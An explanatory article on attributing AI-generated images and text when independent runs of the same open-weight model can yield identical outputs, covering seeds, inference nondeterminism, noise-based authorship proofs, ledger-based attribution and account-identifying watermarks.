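# Provenance and watermarking when several parties can produce the same AI output

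## What an attribution claim says, and how two people can make the same thing

Provenance is where a piece of content came from and how people or programs changed it afterwards. An attribution claim is a statement about one part of that history. The claim may be that AI produced a text, picture or sound, that the output came from a given model or company, that a given account or person produced it, or that one party produced it before another. People mostly base such claims on watermarks (patterns hidden in the content itself), Content Credentials (signed records attached to a file) and output logs (a company's records of what its users asked for and received).

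These tools suit a company that runs its own model on its own servers for customers with accounts, but they suit open-weight models much less well. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, anyone can run the model on a private computer, where the developer sees neither the prompts nor the results. Two strangers can also produce the same picture, because the same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the same result.

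### Two strangers and one picture

The following case is invented, but the model is real. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of its image model *FLUX.2 [dev]*, which has 32 billion parameters and, in a compressed version, runs on a consumer graphics card. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, includes a worked example with a prompt for a realistic photograph of a hermit crab living in a soda can on a sunlit beach, a few settings, and a seed of 42, which starts the random-number generator. The page lists 223,253 downloads in a single month.

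Suppose two strangers, Ruth and Dan, each download the same image model and run its example unchanged on the same kind of graphics card. They get the same picture. Ruth keeps hers. Dan posts his with a caption falsely claiming that a named hotel dumps its rubbish on the beach in the picture. Other people repost the picture, Dan deletes his account, and the hotel hires an investigator, who has the picture and wants to find its source.

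Apart from the caption, none of this is unusual. Users of CivitAI, a site for sharing AI pictures, post the prompt, seed and sampler settings with their images, and the study *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* drew its 2025 dataset from such posts. Dan has also broken the model's licence, which forbids defamatory use, but that does not help anyone find him.

### How separate runs come to agree

A language model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The randomness comes from a generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence and so, other things being equal, the same draws.

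In diffusion models, the common type of image model, most of the randomness comes at the start. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, write the process as image = L_m(e, s), where e is the prompt in numerical form, m stands for settings such as the number of steps, and s is the starting block of random noise, which the program derives from the seed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open-weight model, that block holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, all determined by one seed. The model gradually removes the noise, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. FLUX.2 belongs to a closely related type that also starts from noise.

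PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a note on the software that many of these models run on, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases, across platforms, or between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide likewise aims for the same result only within a tolerance. Ruth's and Dan's files may therefore differ in details too small to see. These differences are of little use to the investigator, since other people with the same card and software would share them, and reposting tends to recompress the file anyway.

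Two people can get the same output by sharing a seed. Their outputs can also match because the task leaves little free choice, or because one of them copied the other.

Two people who use the same seed usually do so because somebody published it. If each lets the software pick a seed, they will almost never get the same one, because seeds commonly range into the billions.

When a task leaves little free choice, two people can get the same output without sharing anything. OpenAI (2023) used the question "What color is the sky?" in its terms of use to warn customers that others might receive the same reply. Free choice is usually measured as entropy, in bits. Ten bits correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outputs, so two independent runs match about once in a thousand tries. If the outputs are not equally likely but the entropy is the same, matches are more common. Even open-ended questions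 may leave less choice than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to such questions, some with long word-for-word overlaps. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) showed that much of the measured similarity is what any two answers to one prompt have in common, such as language, topic and length, but the word-for-word overlap matters more for attribution.

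Dan might have saved the crab picture from Ruth's online gallery instead of running FLUX.2 himself. The pixels would be the same, so an investigator who looks only at the picture cannot tell a copy from a second run.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

The easiest claim to support is that AI made the picture. It may also be the most useful claim for the hotel, because a picture invented by a model isn't evidence that anyone dumped rubbish on a beach. The investigator needs some trait that AI output has and that photographs (or, for text, human writing) lack, either a mark that the software added or a regularity that a detector has learned to recognise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the leading models can already tell AI text from human writing.

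Naming the model is harder, because the trait must now separate one model from every other, including models the investigator has never heard of. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, tried to tell images by OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from real ones and from the output of many other generators. A simple classifier trained on a few known generators gave them a strong baseline, but it struggled with images from generators outside the training set and needed unlabelled images from the internet to do substantially better on them. Ordinary reposting can also interfere with attribution. According to *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), compression and noise can shift the scores such methods rely on and hide the differences between sources. Text is hard to attribute because models from different laboratories have come to write alike. *Frontier models need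 only one text to unmask its human or AI author* also tests attribution among 34 models, scoring the laboratory, model family and exact version separately because a guess can be right about one and wrong about another.

An investigator who suspects that FLUX.2 made the crab image can run the published example. If the same crab comes out in the same can, that is better evidence than a classifier's result, and about the strongest evidence there can be for a model. It is still not evidence for a provider, because FLUX.2 has open weights and the operator can be someone other than the developer. In this case, Black Forest Labs trained the model and Ruth and Dan ran it.

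To claim that a particular account made the picture, the investigator needs a record that ties the picture to that account, and naming a person also requires evidence that ties the account to them. Providers' contracts partly settle this second link. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid customers to share their login details and hold them responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, but the terms don't establish who was typing. Ruth and Dan had no such account, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as files on Dan's computer, a saved prompt, or the platform's record of who uploaded the post.

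In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), the plaintiff said that he had made a portrait with Stable Diffusion and that the defendant had used it with a poem without permission. The defendant had found the picture through a web search and could no longer identify the source. The plaintiff submitted a video in which he remade the picture by downloading publicly available models, entering his prompts and settings, changing the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and finally adding a few words to the prompt. He had copied nearly all of his negative prompt (the list of things the model should avoid) from a forum. The court recognised copyright in the picture.

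Re-creation failed in a later case before the same court. *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that a creator named Zhou claimed copyright in a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant but had kept no records of generating it. During the lawsuit, Zhou used the same software to simulate the process. The court held that the simulation only described the finished image and did not reproduce the original prompts. It ruled for the defendant, and an appeal court upheld the decision. Both cases were about copyright, so they depended on creative effort as well as on who had done the work, but they suggest that investigators should give records made at the time much more weight than a later demonstration.

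Anyone who claims to have made a picture first needs reliable dates for both parties, and a publication date shows only the latest time a picture could have been made. Platforms can search for earlier copies with content fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that stay similar when the file changes slightly. But Lee and colleagues point out that anyone can timestamp an object without being its author. They propose that creators derive the seed from their own identity before generating, so that a later rerun connects the picture to them. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, they put the chance that a random attempt would produce a false match at 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly one in a quadrillion, even after compression and other common changes. This could protect Ruth if she wanted credit, but it does nothing about Dan, who doesn't want credit. If they each ran the example independently,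 an earlier date for one picture would not make the other a copy.

### Watermarks, Content Credentials and logs

A watermark enters the content during generation or just afterwards. It may indicate only that a certain system was used, or it may carry an identifier that leads to more information. A user-identifying watermark carries a code for one account. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes private watermarks, which only a small group such as the company's own staff can check, from restricted ones, which selected partners can check, and public ones. Actual systems do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Since May 2026 OpenAI has put SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, into its images, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026)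 describes a public checking tool that at launch covered only OpenAI's own content. If the tool finds no mark, it gives no definite verdict, because someone may have removed the mark.

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The program or camera that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, a record of the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, and signs it with its own private key. Anyone with compatible software can check whether the file or the record has been altered since, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The signature identifies the tool, and the core standard does not directly address who was using it, although extensions can add a name. Adding a record is voluntary and people can remove it, so the US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* (2025), written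 with British, Canadian and Australian agencies, warns readers not to distrust a file merely because it lacks one.

An output log is a provider's record of prompts, outputs, accounts and times. Of the three, it comes closest to identifying a person, but it is the only one that outsiders cannot inspect unless the provider cooperates or a legal order compels it to. Some governments require providers to keep such logs, and Young and colleagues cite China's rules on synthetic content as an example.

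All three depend on whoever runs the model. If Dan had used the paid FLUX.2 service, his picture would have come with a signed C2PA record, and the company might have had an account to look up. For the downloadable model, the *FLUX.2 [dev]* page describes an example of watermarking in the developer's code and links to the C2PA standard. Whether the pictures carry a watermark or a C2PA record depends on Ruth and Dan and the software they chose. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can run open-weight models without the developer's oversight, and that no developer can fully withdraw a model once copies are out. Even if a watermark survived, it would be the same in both pictures.

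### Evidence that fits two suspects equally

Forensic scientists have a measure for this problem, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. For the crab,

likelihood ratio = P(this picture, if Ruth made it) / P(this picture, if Dan made it).

Given the published example, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. If the investigator already thought Dan three times as likely as Ruth, say because he had quarrelled with the hotel, the picture leaves the odds at about three to one. It would also leave the odds roughly unchanged between any other two people who had downloaded the model and seen the page.

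The same picture can be overwhelming evidence on another question, such as whether it came from the published example or a camera. The ratio is then enormous, because no photographer is going to produce that crab pixel for pixel. The strength of the evidence can also depend on secrecy. The plaintiff in *Li v. Liu* could reproduce his portrait with a ten-digit seed. Someone who had only seen the picture would be very unlikely to do that, provided that the plaintiff had kept the seed to himself and nobody could work it out from the image. If he had posted the seed next to the portrait, reproducing the portrait would have done almost nothing to distinguish him from anyone who had read the post.

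The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against the prosecutor's fallacy. Here, that would mean concluding that Dan almost certainly made the picture because, if he ran the example, the picture would almost certainly look like this. The guidance also distinguishes the source of a trace from what a person did. The hotel's complaint is about the caption, and if Dan took the crab from Ruth's gallery, correctly tracing the picture would lead to Ruth, who never wrote a caption.

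## Experiments on when separate runs give the same output

Ruth and Dan got the same crab because they used the same model, seed, software and kind of graphics card. Changing any of these can change the output. Even when all of them stay the same, a language model on a busy server can give different answers to the same request.

### A thousand identical requests

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect and every answer should be the same.

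The thousand answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common version appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server usually handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics card splits up its long sums. One customer's probabilities therefore vary very slightly with how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't change the answer, but if two tokens are almost equally likely to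 come next, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from the new token.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that the card adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand answers then matched. In a separate test with a smaller model, the corrected software took 42 seconds to process a thousand short requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar correction for SGLang, another program for running language models on servers.

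Thinking Machines Lab also points out that the same calculation on the same graphics card, with the same software and the same batch, normally gives exactly the same result. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and sends one request at a time has no other customers to change the batch, so private computers may repeat their outputs more reliably than commercial services do. Two different private computers may not match each other, however. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics cards, could significantly change the answers. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were especially sensitive because a small early difference could change all the later working.

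If an investigator sends a suspect's prompt to the same service and gets a different text, that is only weak evidence that the service did not write the suspicious one. In the Feynman counts, two of the thousand answers picked at random have a 1.6% to 7.2% chance of matching in full. At that rate, a rerun would produce something different more than nine times in ten even if the service did write the suspicious text. A full match over 1,000 tokens would be very strong evidence that the text came from that model and prompt, but it would not identify the person who sent the request.

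### From noise to picture

An image model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each calculated from the current block of numbers and the prompt. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) used samplers that add nothing random after the start, so the seed alone determines the picture for a given model, prompt and settings. Some other samplers add fresh noise along the way, but it comes from the same generator, so a fixed seed normally fixes it too.

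Rounding errors probably affect pictures less than text, because an image model of this kind doesn't choose between words. A small error changes some values slightly and tends to stay small. Lee and colleagues assume that these models are smooth, meaning that a slight change in the starting noise, the prompt's numerical form or the settings changes the picture only slightly. In their comparison, the distances between finished pictures were roughly proportional to the distances between the starting noise that produced them.

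They also tested whether a regenerated picture still matched a damaged copy of the original. Across 48 combinations of model, type of damage and strictness of the test, with 100 prompts each, there was one wrong rejection, which followed very heavy JPEG compression. They list only one type of graphics card for these experiments, so the result covers damage to the file but doesn't show how much pictures differ between computers.

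Changing how the program turns the seed into noise has much larger effects. A computer's main processor and its graphics card use different random-number generators, so seed 42 can give unrelated noise on each, and the two pictures may have little in common beyond the subject. Lee and colleagues advise creators who may later want to prove authorship to archive the exact model and software they used. If the original model has disappeared, they would treat the claim as unverifiable rather than false. Likewise, if FLUX.2 produced a different crab on the hotel investigator's computer, the investigator should check the setup first.

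### A secret seed as proof of authorship

Traces of the starting noise survive in the finished picture, and Goren and colleagues found them strong enough to serve as a proof of authorship. They first convert the picture into the compressed form in which the model works, using an encoder that is often public even when the model is private. They then compare it with the noise that the claimed seed produces:

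score = (z · ε) / (‖z‖ ‖ε‖),

where z is the compressed picture and ε is the noise, each written as a long list of numbers. This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By chance alone the score strays from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the length of the lists. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, d is 16,384, so a typical chance score is about 1/128, or 0.008.

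Goren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.102 for this model, which a randomly chosen seed would pass with a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸. Pictures tested against their true seeds scored 0.482 on average. The scores were lower for newer and larger models, but so were the thresholds:

| Model | Length of lists (d) | Threshold | Average score with the true seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.102 | 0.482 |
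| Stable Diffusion XL | 65,536 | 0.051 | 0.431 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 262,144 | 0.0255 | 0.197 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 262,144 | 0.0255 | 0.202 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 1,297,920 | 0.0115 | 0.068 |

At least 99% of the outputs passed for every model. One prompt that failed on both Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell asked for a minimalist company logo. The pictures had large areas of plain colour that kept too little of the noise.

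The proof works only if a stranger cannot find a seed that fits somebody else's picture. The program therefore puts the seed through a cryptographic hash, a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, before making the noise. A stranger may be able to estimate the starting noise from the picture but still cannot find a seed that produces it. The creator can later show the seed to an independent checker, who needs the public encoder but not the model. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) had already reported that starting noise could serve as a watermark when the company kept the model's weights and an extra value secret.

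Once other people know the seed, the proof loses most of its value. In Goren and colleagues' procedure for disputes, each claimant hands over a picture and a seed, and the checker tests each seed against both pictures. If only one claimant's seed passes both tests, that person wins. If both do, the dispute stays unresolved, as it would for Ruth and Dan, who would both hand over the number 42.

A creator who reveals a secret seed to win one dispute risks losing the next. Goren and colleagues avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people show they hold a suitable secret without revealing it. In this version, part of the seed is a public statement naming the owner, so the proof supports only a claim in that name.

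Lee and colleagues instead derive the seed from the creator's registered identity, which requires no secret. They object that with NoisePrints, a leaked secret invalidates the claim, and rival claims then have to be settled by timestamps. But because the identity is public, anyone can generate a picture with it. A match would show that somebody had entered Ruth's identity, and the hotel would still have to find out whether it was Ruth who entered it.

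### Similar answers without a shared seed

With text, the question itself can push separate runs towards the same answer.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1.0, which allows a lot of random variation. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

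The percentages measure closeness of meaning, and two answers can score highly without sharing a sentence, or even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the threshold the earlier study treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence probably remains after accounting for these high scores.

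Different models sometimes produce the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Most of the models must use this metaphor often, so an investigator who found it in an anonymous text would learn very little about which model wrote the text.

Identical wording is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the length of the text and how much of the content the prompt supplies. The Qwen motto is nine words long, its main ideas come from the request, and both models belong to one company, so I would not find the match very surprising. A whole page that matched word for word would be much harder to explain unless the two runs had something more in common or one person had copied the other.

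### Invented package names

Separate runs also agree in a more surprising way when models write code. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install a package (a ready-made software component) that does not exist. Criminals can register the invented name and publish malware under it, so security researchers have studied these names closely.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five recent models from four companies about 40,000 programming questions each and collected 199,840 answers. The answers contained 2,282 different invented names, including 104 that all five models had invented. Those 104 names appeared 2,699 times in total, or about 26 times each on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped the most, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that either had invented.

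Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and posts, which often call a package by an informal name, and that they apply naming conventions too widely. Of the 104 invented names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Two programmers with the same non-existent package in their code may therefore have used different models, and neither necessarily copied the other.

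Rarer names may be better clues. Churilov's experiment repeats an earlier one by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. In a larger sample, though, other models might also produce some of those names. Churilov took only one answer per question from each model, so the results show names recurring across models and questions, but not how often one model repeats a name when asked the same question again.

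### A watermark that makes output repeat

A watermark can also make separate runs give the same output. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a text watermark from Meta, notes that the older Gumbel-max method always does this for a fixed prompt and secret key.

Instead of drawing each token at random, the program uses the secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

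R^(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model gave that token. Suppose the model gives "Queens" a probability of 0.6 and "New" a probability of 0.4, and the key produces R = 0.5 for "Queens" and R = 0.7 for "New". The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the program picks "New". Over many different keys it would pick "Queens" 60% of the time, just as ordinary sampling would. With one key and the same preceding text, it picks "New" every time.

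If a provider used a single key for all customers, two customers entering the same prompt would get the same text with the same watermark, apart from the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab found. The watermark could then help show that the text came from the provider, but not which customer generated it, and the matching text would not be evidence that one customer had copied the other.

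TextSeal brings back some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. This leaves at most two possible tokens at each step, so a ten-token answer to a given prompt has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, both keys usually give the same one, so the actual number of versions is smaller. SynthID, the watermark in Google's Gemini, avoids the fixed output with a different sampling method.

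### How often outputs match in ordinary use

These experiments cannot show how often ordinary users get identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one prompt at zero temperature, Churilov used a fixed set of programming questions, and Jiang and colleagues mainly measured how similar outputs were in meaning. The rate in daily use also depends on how often people type the same prompt, which settings they use and how long the answers are. A provider could count duplicates in its output logs, but nobody has such logs for all the private computers that run open-weight models.

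The missing rate, how often separate requests return the same text, matters most when someone has to decide between coincidence and copying. Suppose two students hand in the same AI-written paragraph, and a teacher wants to know whether one copied the other or each got it from a chatbot. If one copied, a match is almost certain. If separate requests would produce that paragraph twice only once in a thousand tries, a match is about a thousand times more probable under copying. If the text is a one-line definition that half of all requests return, a match is only about twice as probable under copying, and the teacher would need other evidence.

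## What has been proved about tracing an output to its source

Real output logs are incomplete and private, so Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, suppose that a provider keeps a perfect record of everything its model has written. They then ask which texts the provider could fairly claim as its own.

### A perfect log and a rule for using it

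Song and Shahabi call this record a ledger. It lists every prompt and its response in order, and the provider can add entries but never change them. The simplest rule would let the provider claim any passage that appears in the ledger.

A text's appearance in the log is not enough to establish its source, because a language model will usually repeat text when given a prompt such as "copy: ...". Anyone could therefore plant a page of *The Hobbit* in the log, and the provider could then claim Tolkien's page.

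Song and Shahabi add a selection rule. For each passage in a response, the rule takes the prompt, the response so far and the passage, and returns yes or no as soon as the model finishes the passage. Later text cannot reverse a yes. A passage is attributable to the provider if the rule returns yes for it anywhere in the ledger.

A rule is sound if an adversary almost never succeeds in the following test, whatever the string and the prompts. Someone picks a string before the ledger exists. The adversary, who knows the string, then sends the model a limited number of prompts to try to make the string attributable. Under a sound rule, an adversary can almost never make a common phrase attributable, because anyone could have listed the phrase in advance.

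One sound rule accepts a passage only if the model gave it a probability of at most 2^−α, given the prompt and the text before it. The number α sets how strict the rule is. For any string fixed in advance,

P(the string becomes attributable) ≤ T · 2^−α,

where T is the total length of the responses. The proof is short. At any position in the responses, either the model gives the string a probability above the limit, and the rule rejects it, or the model produces it there with a probability of at most 2^−α. Adding up the T positions gives the bound. If α is 100 and the model writes a trillion tokens, the bound is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If α is 30, the same sum comes to about 930, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless. The copy prompt fails under this rule because it pushes the probability of Tolkien's page close to 1.

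Song and Shahabi also prove that a rule cannot be sound if it accepts passages that the model was reasonably likely to produce. For example, even if a provider has a perfect record of its model answering "blue" to a question about the sky, the answer cannot be attributed to that model, because many other sources would have given it too.

### Two providers with the same model

Song and Shahabi conclude from soundness that if two providers run the same open-weight model and keep separate ledgers, their sets of attributable strings will almost certainly have nothing in common. If the first provider's ledger is already complete, its attributable strings are fixed independently of the second ledger, so the second provider's model will almost never make any of them attributable.

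This seems to solve the investigator's problem. Ruth's computer and Dan's could each count as a provider with its own ledger, and a long passage attributable to one would not be attributable to the other.

The result applies only to ledgers that the two parties generate independently, with fresh random draws for every response. Song and Shahabi do not discuss seeds, but on a plain reading of their definition, a shared seed violates this condition. Suppose Ruth and Dan run the same language model on the same prompt with the same seed, and both get the same 500-word story. The model gave that story a very low probability, so the rule accepts it in both Ruth's ledger and Dan's, and the two accepted sets overlap.

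Soundness also fails. Once the prompt and seed are public, anyone can compute the story in advance and enter it in a new ledger with a single run. The rule detects the copy prompt because that prompt makes the text probable, but it doesn't detect the published seed, which determines which improbable story the model produces without changing the model's probabilities.

A commercial provider can restore the condition by drawing its own secret random numbers and not letting customers set the seed, but nobody can make Ruth and Dan do the same on their own computers.

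### The arithmetic of coincidence

Independent runs can still match by luck, and the chance is easy to write down. If the model produces output y with probability p(y), two independent runs on the same prompt give the same output with probability

Σ p(y)² = 2^−H,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. H is the collision entropy, in bits.

Collision entropy can be much lower than ordinary entropy. Suppose a model returns one stock answer half the time and otherwise picks among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers. Its ordinary entropy is 51 bits, but two runs both return the stock answer a quarter of the time, so its collision entropy is only 2 bits.

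The number of runs matters too. A hundred million runs of one prompt make about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and each pair is a chance to match:

| Collision entropy | Chance that one given pair matches | Expected matching pairs in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.4 |
| 30 bits | about 1 in a billion | 4.7 million |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 4.9 trillion |
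| 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 2.5 quadrillion |

In the 30-bit row, if there are two suspects and one of them certainly made the text, the chance that the other independently got the same text is about one in a billion. If an investigator instead searches the records of all 100 million runs, and the possible outputs are equally likely, there is roughly a 9% chance that at least one other user received the same text. An investigator who quoted the one-in-a-billion figure for a single match found this way would overstate the evidence.

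The seed also limits the entropy. When everything except the seed is fixed, there can be no more different outputs than seeds. If the software picks from 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, the collision entropy for one prompt cannot exceed 32 bits, however much detail the picture contains. With that many seeds, a hundred million people running the same prompt on identical setups would produce at least a million matching pairs on average.

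### Replacing the log with a key

Song and Shahabi do not expect anyone to publish a real ledger, because it would expose private prompts and some services promise to keep no record. A watermark can replace the ledger. The provider fixes a secret key once, uses it to influence the random draws that generate text, and later tests a text with the key instead of a database.

A watermark is called faithful if its detector and the ledger rule always agree, except in cases that nobody could feasibly find. A known construction provably achieves this for an artificial model that writes random bits. With ordinary language models, the detector can also accept text that someone has altered too heavily for the ledger rule to count, which is a false positive. A positive test on real text is therefore slightly weaker evidence than an entry in the ideal ledger.

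### Watermarks that carry an account number

Even a faithful watermark would identify only the provider. To identify a customer, the provider has to put a code for the customer's account into the text.

One way to trace a text to an account is to adapt the Gumbel-max method, which picks each token using keyed numbers R. The provider includes the account number when calculating R, so each account gets its own values. Two customers who send the same prompt will then usually get different texts if the model has enough plausible tokens to choose from.

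To find which account produced a text, the provider recalculates R for each token, once per account, and scores each account by the average of −ln(1 − R) over the tokens. For the right account, the tokens tend to have high values of R, because those values helped to select them. For any other account, the values are spread evenly and the score averages 1. The provider names the account with the highest score, or treats the text as unmarked if that score falls below a threshold.

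Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, showed what goes wrong as the number of accounts grows. Each extra account is another chance for an unmarked text to score highly by luck. For a text of T tokens, K accounts and a threshold τ, they prove that the false positive rate is at most

1 − (1 − e^(T(τ(1/e − 1) + 1)))^K.

With a threshold of 2 and a text of 50 tokens, the bound is about two in a million for one account, 0.18% for 1,000 accounts and 84% for a million accounts. Doubling the text to 100 tokens lowers the bound for a million accounts to about three in a million. Account codes can therefore be safe in long essays but not in short posts.

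Fu and Russell also tested the problem on a small language model, using mixtures of marked and unmarked answers to 1,000 prompts. The detector wrongly reported 17.8% of the unmarked texts as marked when there were 20 possible accounts, and 29.5% when there were 2,000. These rates are much too high for accusing anyone, but they depend on the thresholds that Fu and Russell chose, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

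Their remedy uses some tokens for a general mark, the same for every customer, and the rest for the account code. The provider tests for the general mark first, and the false positive rate of that test doesn't depend on the number of accounts. With 1,000 accounts, this cut false positives from 23.1% to 10.9%. But the share of texts with a fully correct result, including the right account, fell from 75.4% to 71.5% because fewer tokens carried the code.

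The general mark doesn't stop the provider from naming the wrong customer after correctly detecting marked text. In a variant that required both marks to pass, the share of fully correct results fell from 78.6% with 20 accounts to 68.9% with 2,000, while false positives did not rise. Naming the wrong customer could be worse for the person accused than a false positive, because the text really is AI output from that provider, so the accusation looks sound.

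### Equal treatment for every account code

Account codes have another problem when the next token is predictable. Suppose the model gives its top four tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Many schemes divide the vocabulary into groups and favour one group for each piece of the code. A customer whose group contains the 0.8 token gets natural text and a clear signal, while the others get worse text and a weaker signal.

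*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) divides the probability instead of the vocabulary. It lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and cuts the line into four equal parts. The current piece of the code, scrambled by the secret key, decides which part the program draws from. In the example, three of the parts lie wholly inside the 0.8 token, and the fourth contains the rest of that token and all the other tokens. Averaged over the four parts, the 0.8 token still comes out 80% of the time, so the scheme favours no customer's code.

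The same example shows why predictable text carries little of the code. If the 0.8 token appears in the text, three of the four parts are equally likely to have produced it, so the token gives the detector almost no information about which one the program used. The detector also needs access to the model to recompute the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues accept this requirement because they expect the provider to do the checking, since only the provider can connect a code to a customer.

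In experiments, texts of 300 tokens each carried a 24-bit code, enough for about 16.8 million accounts. The detector recovered 98.9% of the bits from continuations of web pages and 95.0% from long answers to questions. MPAC, an older method that divides the vocabulary, recovered 97.0% and 87.7%, respectively.

These are rates per bit, and identifying an account requires all 24 bits. If errors were independent, the detector would read the whole code correctly about 77% of the time on the web text and 29% on the answers. Errors probably cluster in the harder texts, so the true rates may be higher. Even one wrong bit may produce a code that belongs to someone else. If a provider had given out a million of the 16.8 million codes, a wrong code picked at random would belong to a real customer about 6% of the time. Providers could reduce this risk by leaving most codes unused or adding extra bits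 to catch errors.

### Proofs against framing

The false positives discussed so far are accidental, but someone might also deliberately put a provider's mark on text that its model never wrote. The usual guarantee for watermarks, confusingly also called soundness, covers only people who have had no contact with the keys or marked text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) argues that this is too weak for tracing, since anyone who wants to frame a provider can ask its model for marked text and study it.

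One definition of unforgeability covers an attacker who can get text from the marked model and may even hold the key for checking marks. The attacker must not be able to produce a text that tests as marked unless it is close to something the model wrote for them. The guarantee also protects honest people who read marked text and then write something substantially different.

Lin and colleagues build such a watermark from digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. The program generates text in blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next one. Changing one bit of a block would make an ordinary signature fail the check, so they sign a short summary of each block, which lets the checker test whether two blocks are close without having the original. The checker can also recover the original wording of a slightly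 altered passage, which could help a teacher see what a student changed.

The proof covers only substitutions, where some bits of the encoded text change and the rest stay in place. It does not cover insertions, deletions or paraphrase, although Lin and colleagues think a version for insertions and deletions is achievable. Hiding the signature also requires text with plenty of free choice, so short factual answers may carry no usable mark. Marks can therefore be missed in predictable text, but the protection against forged marks still holds.

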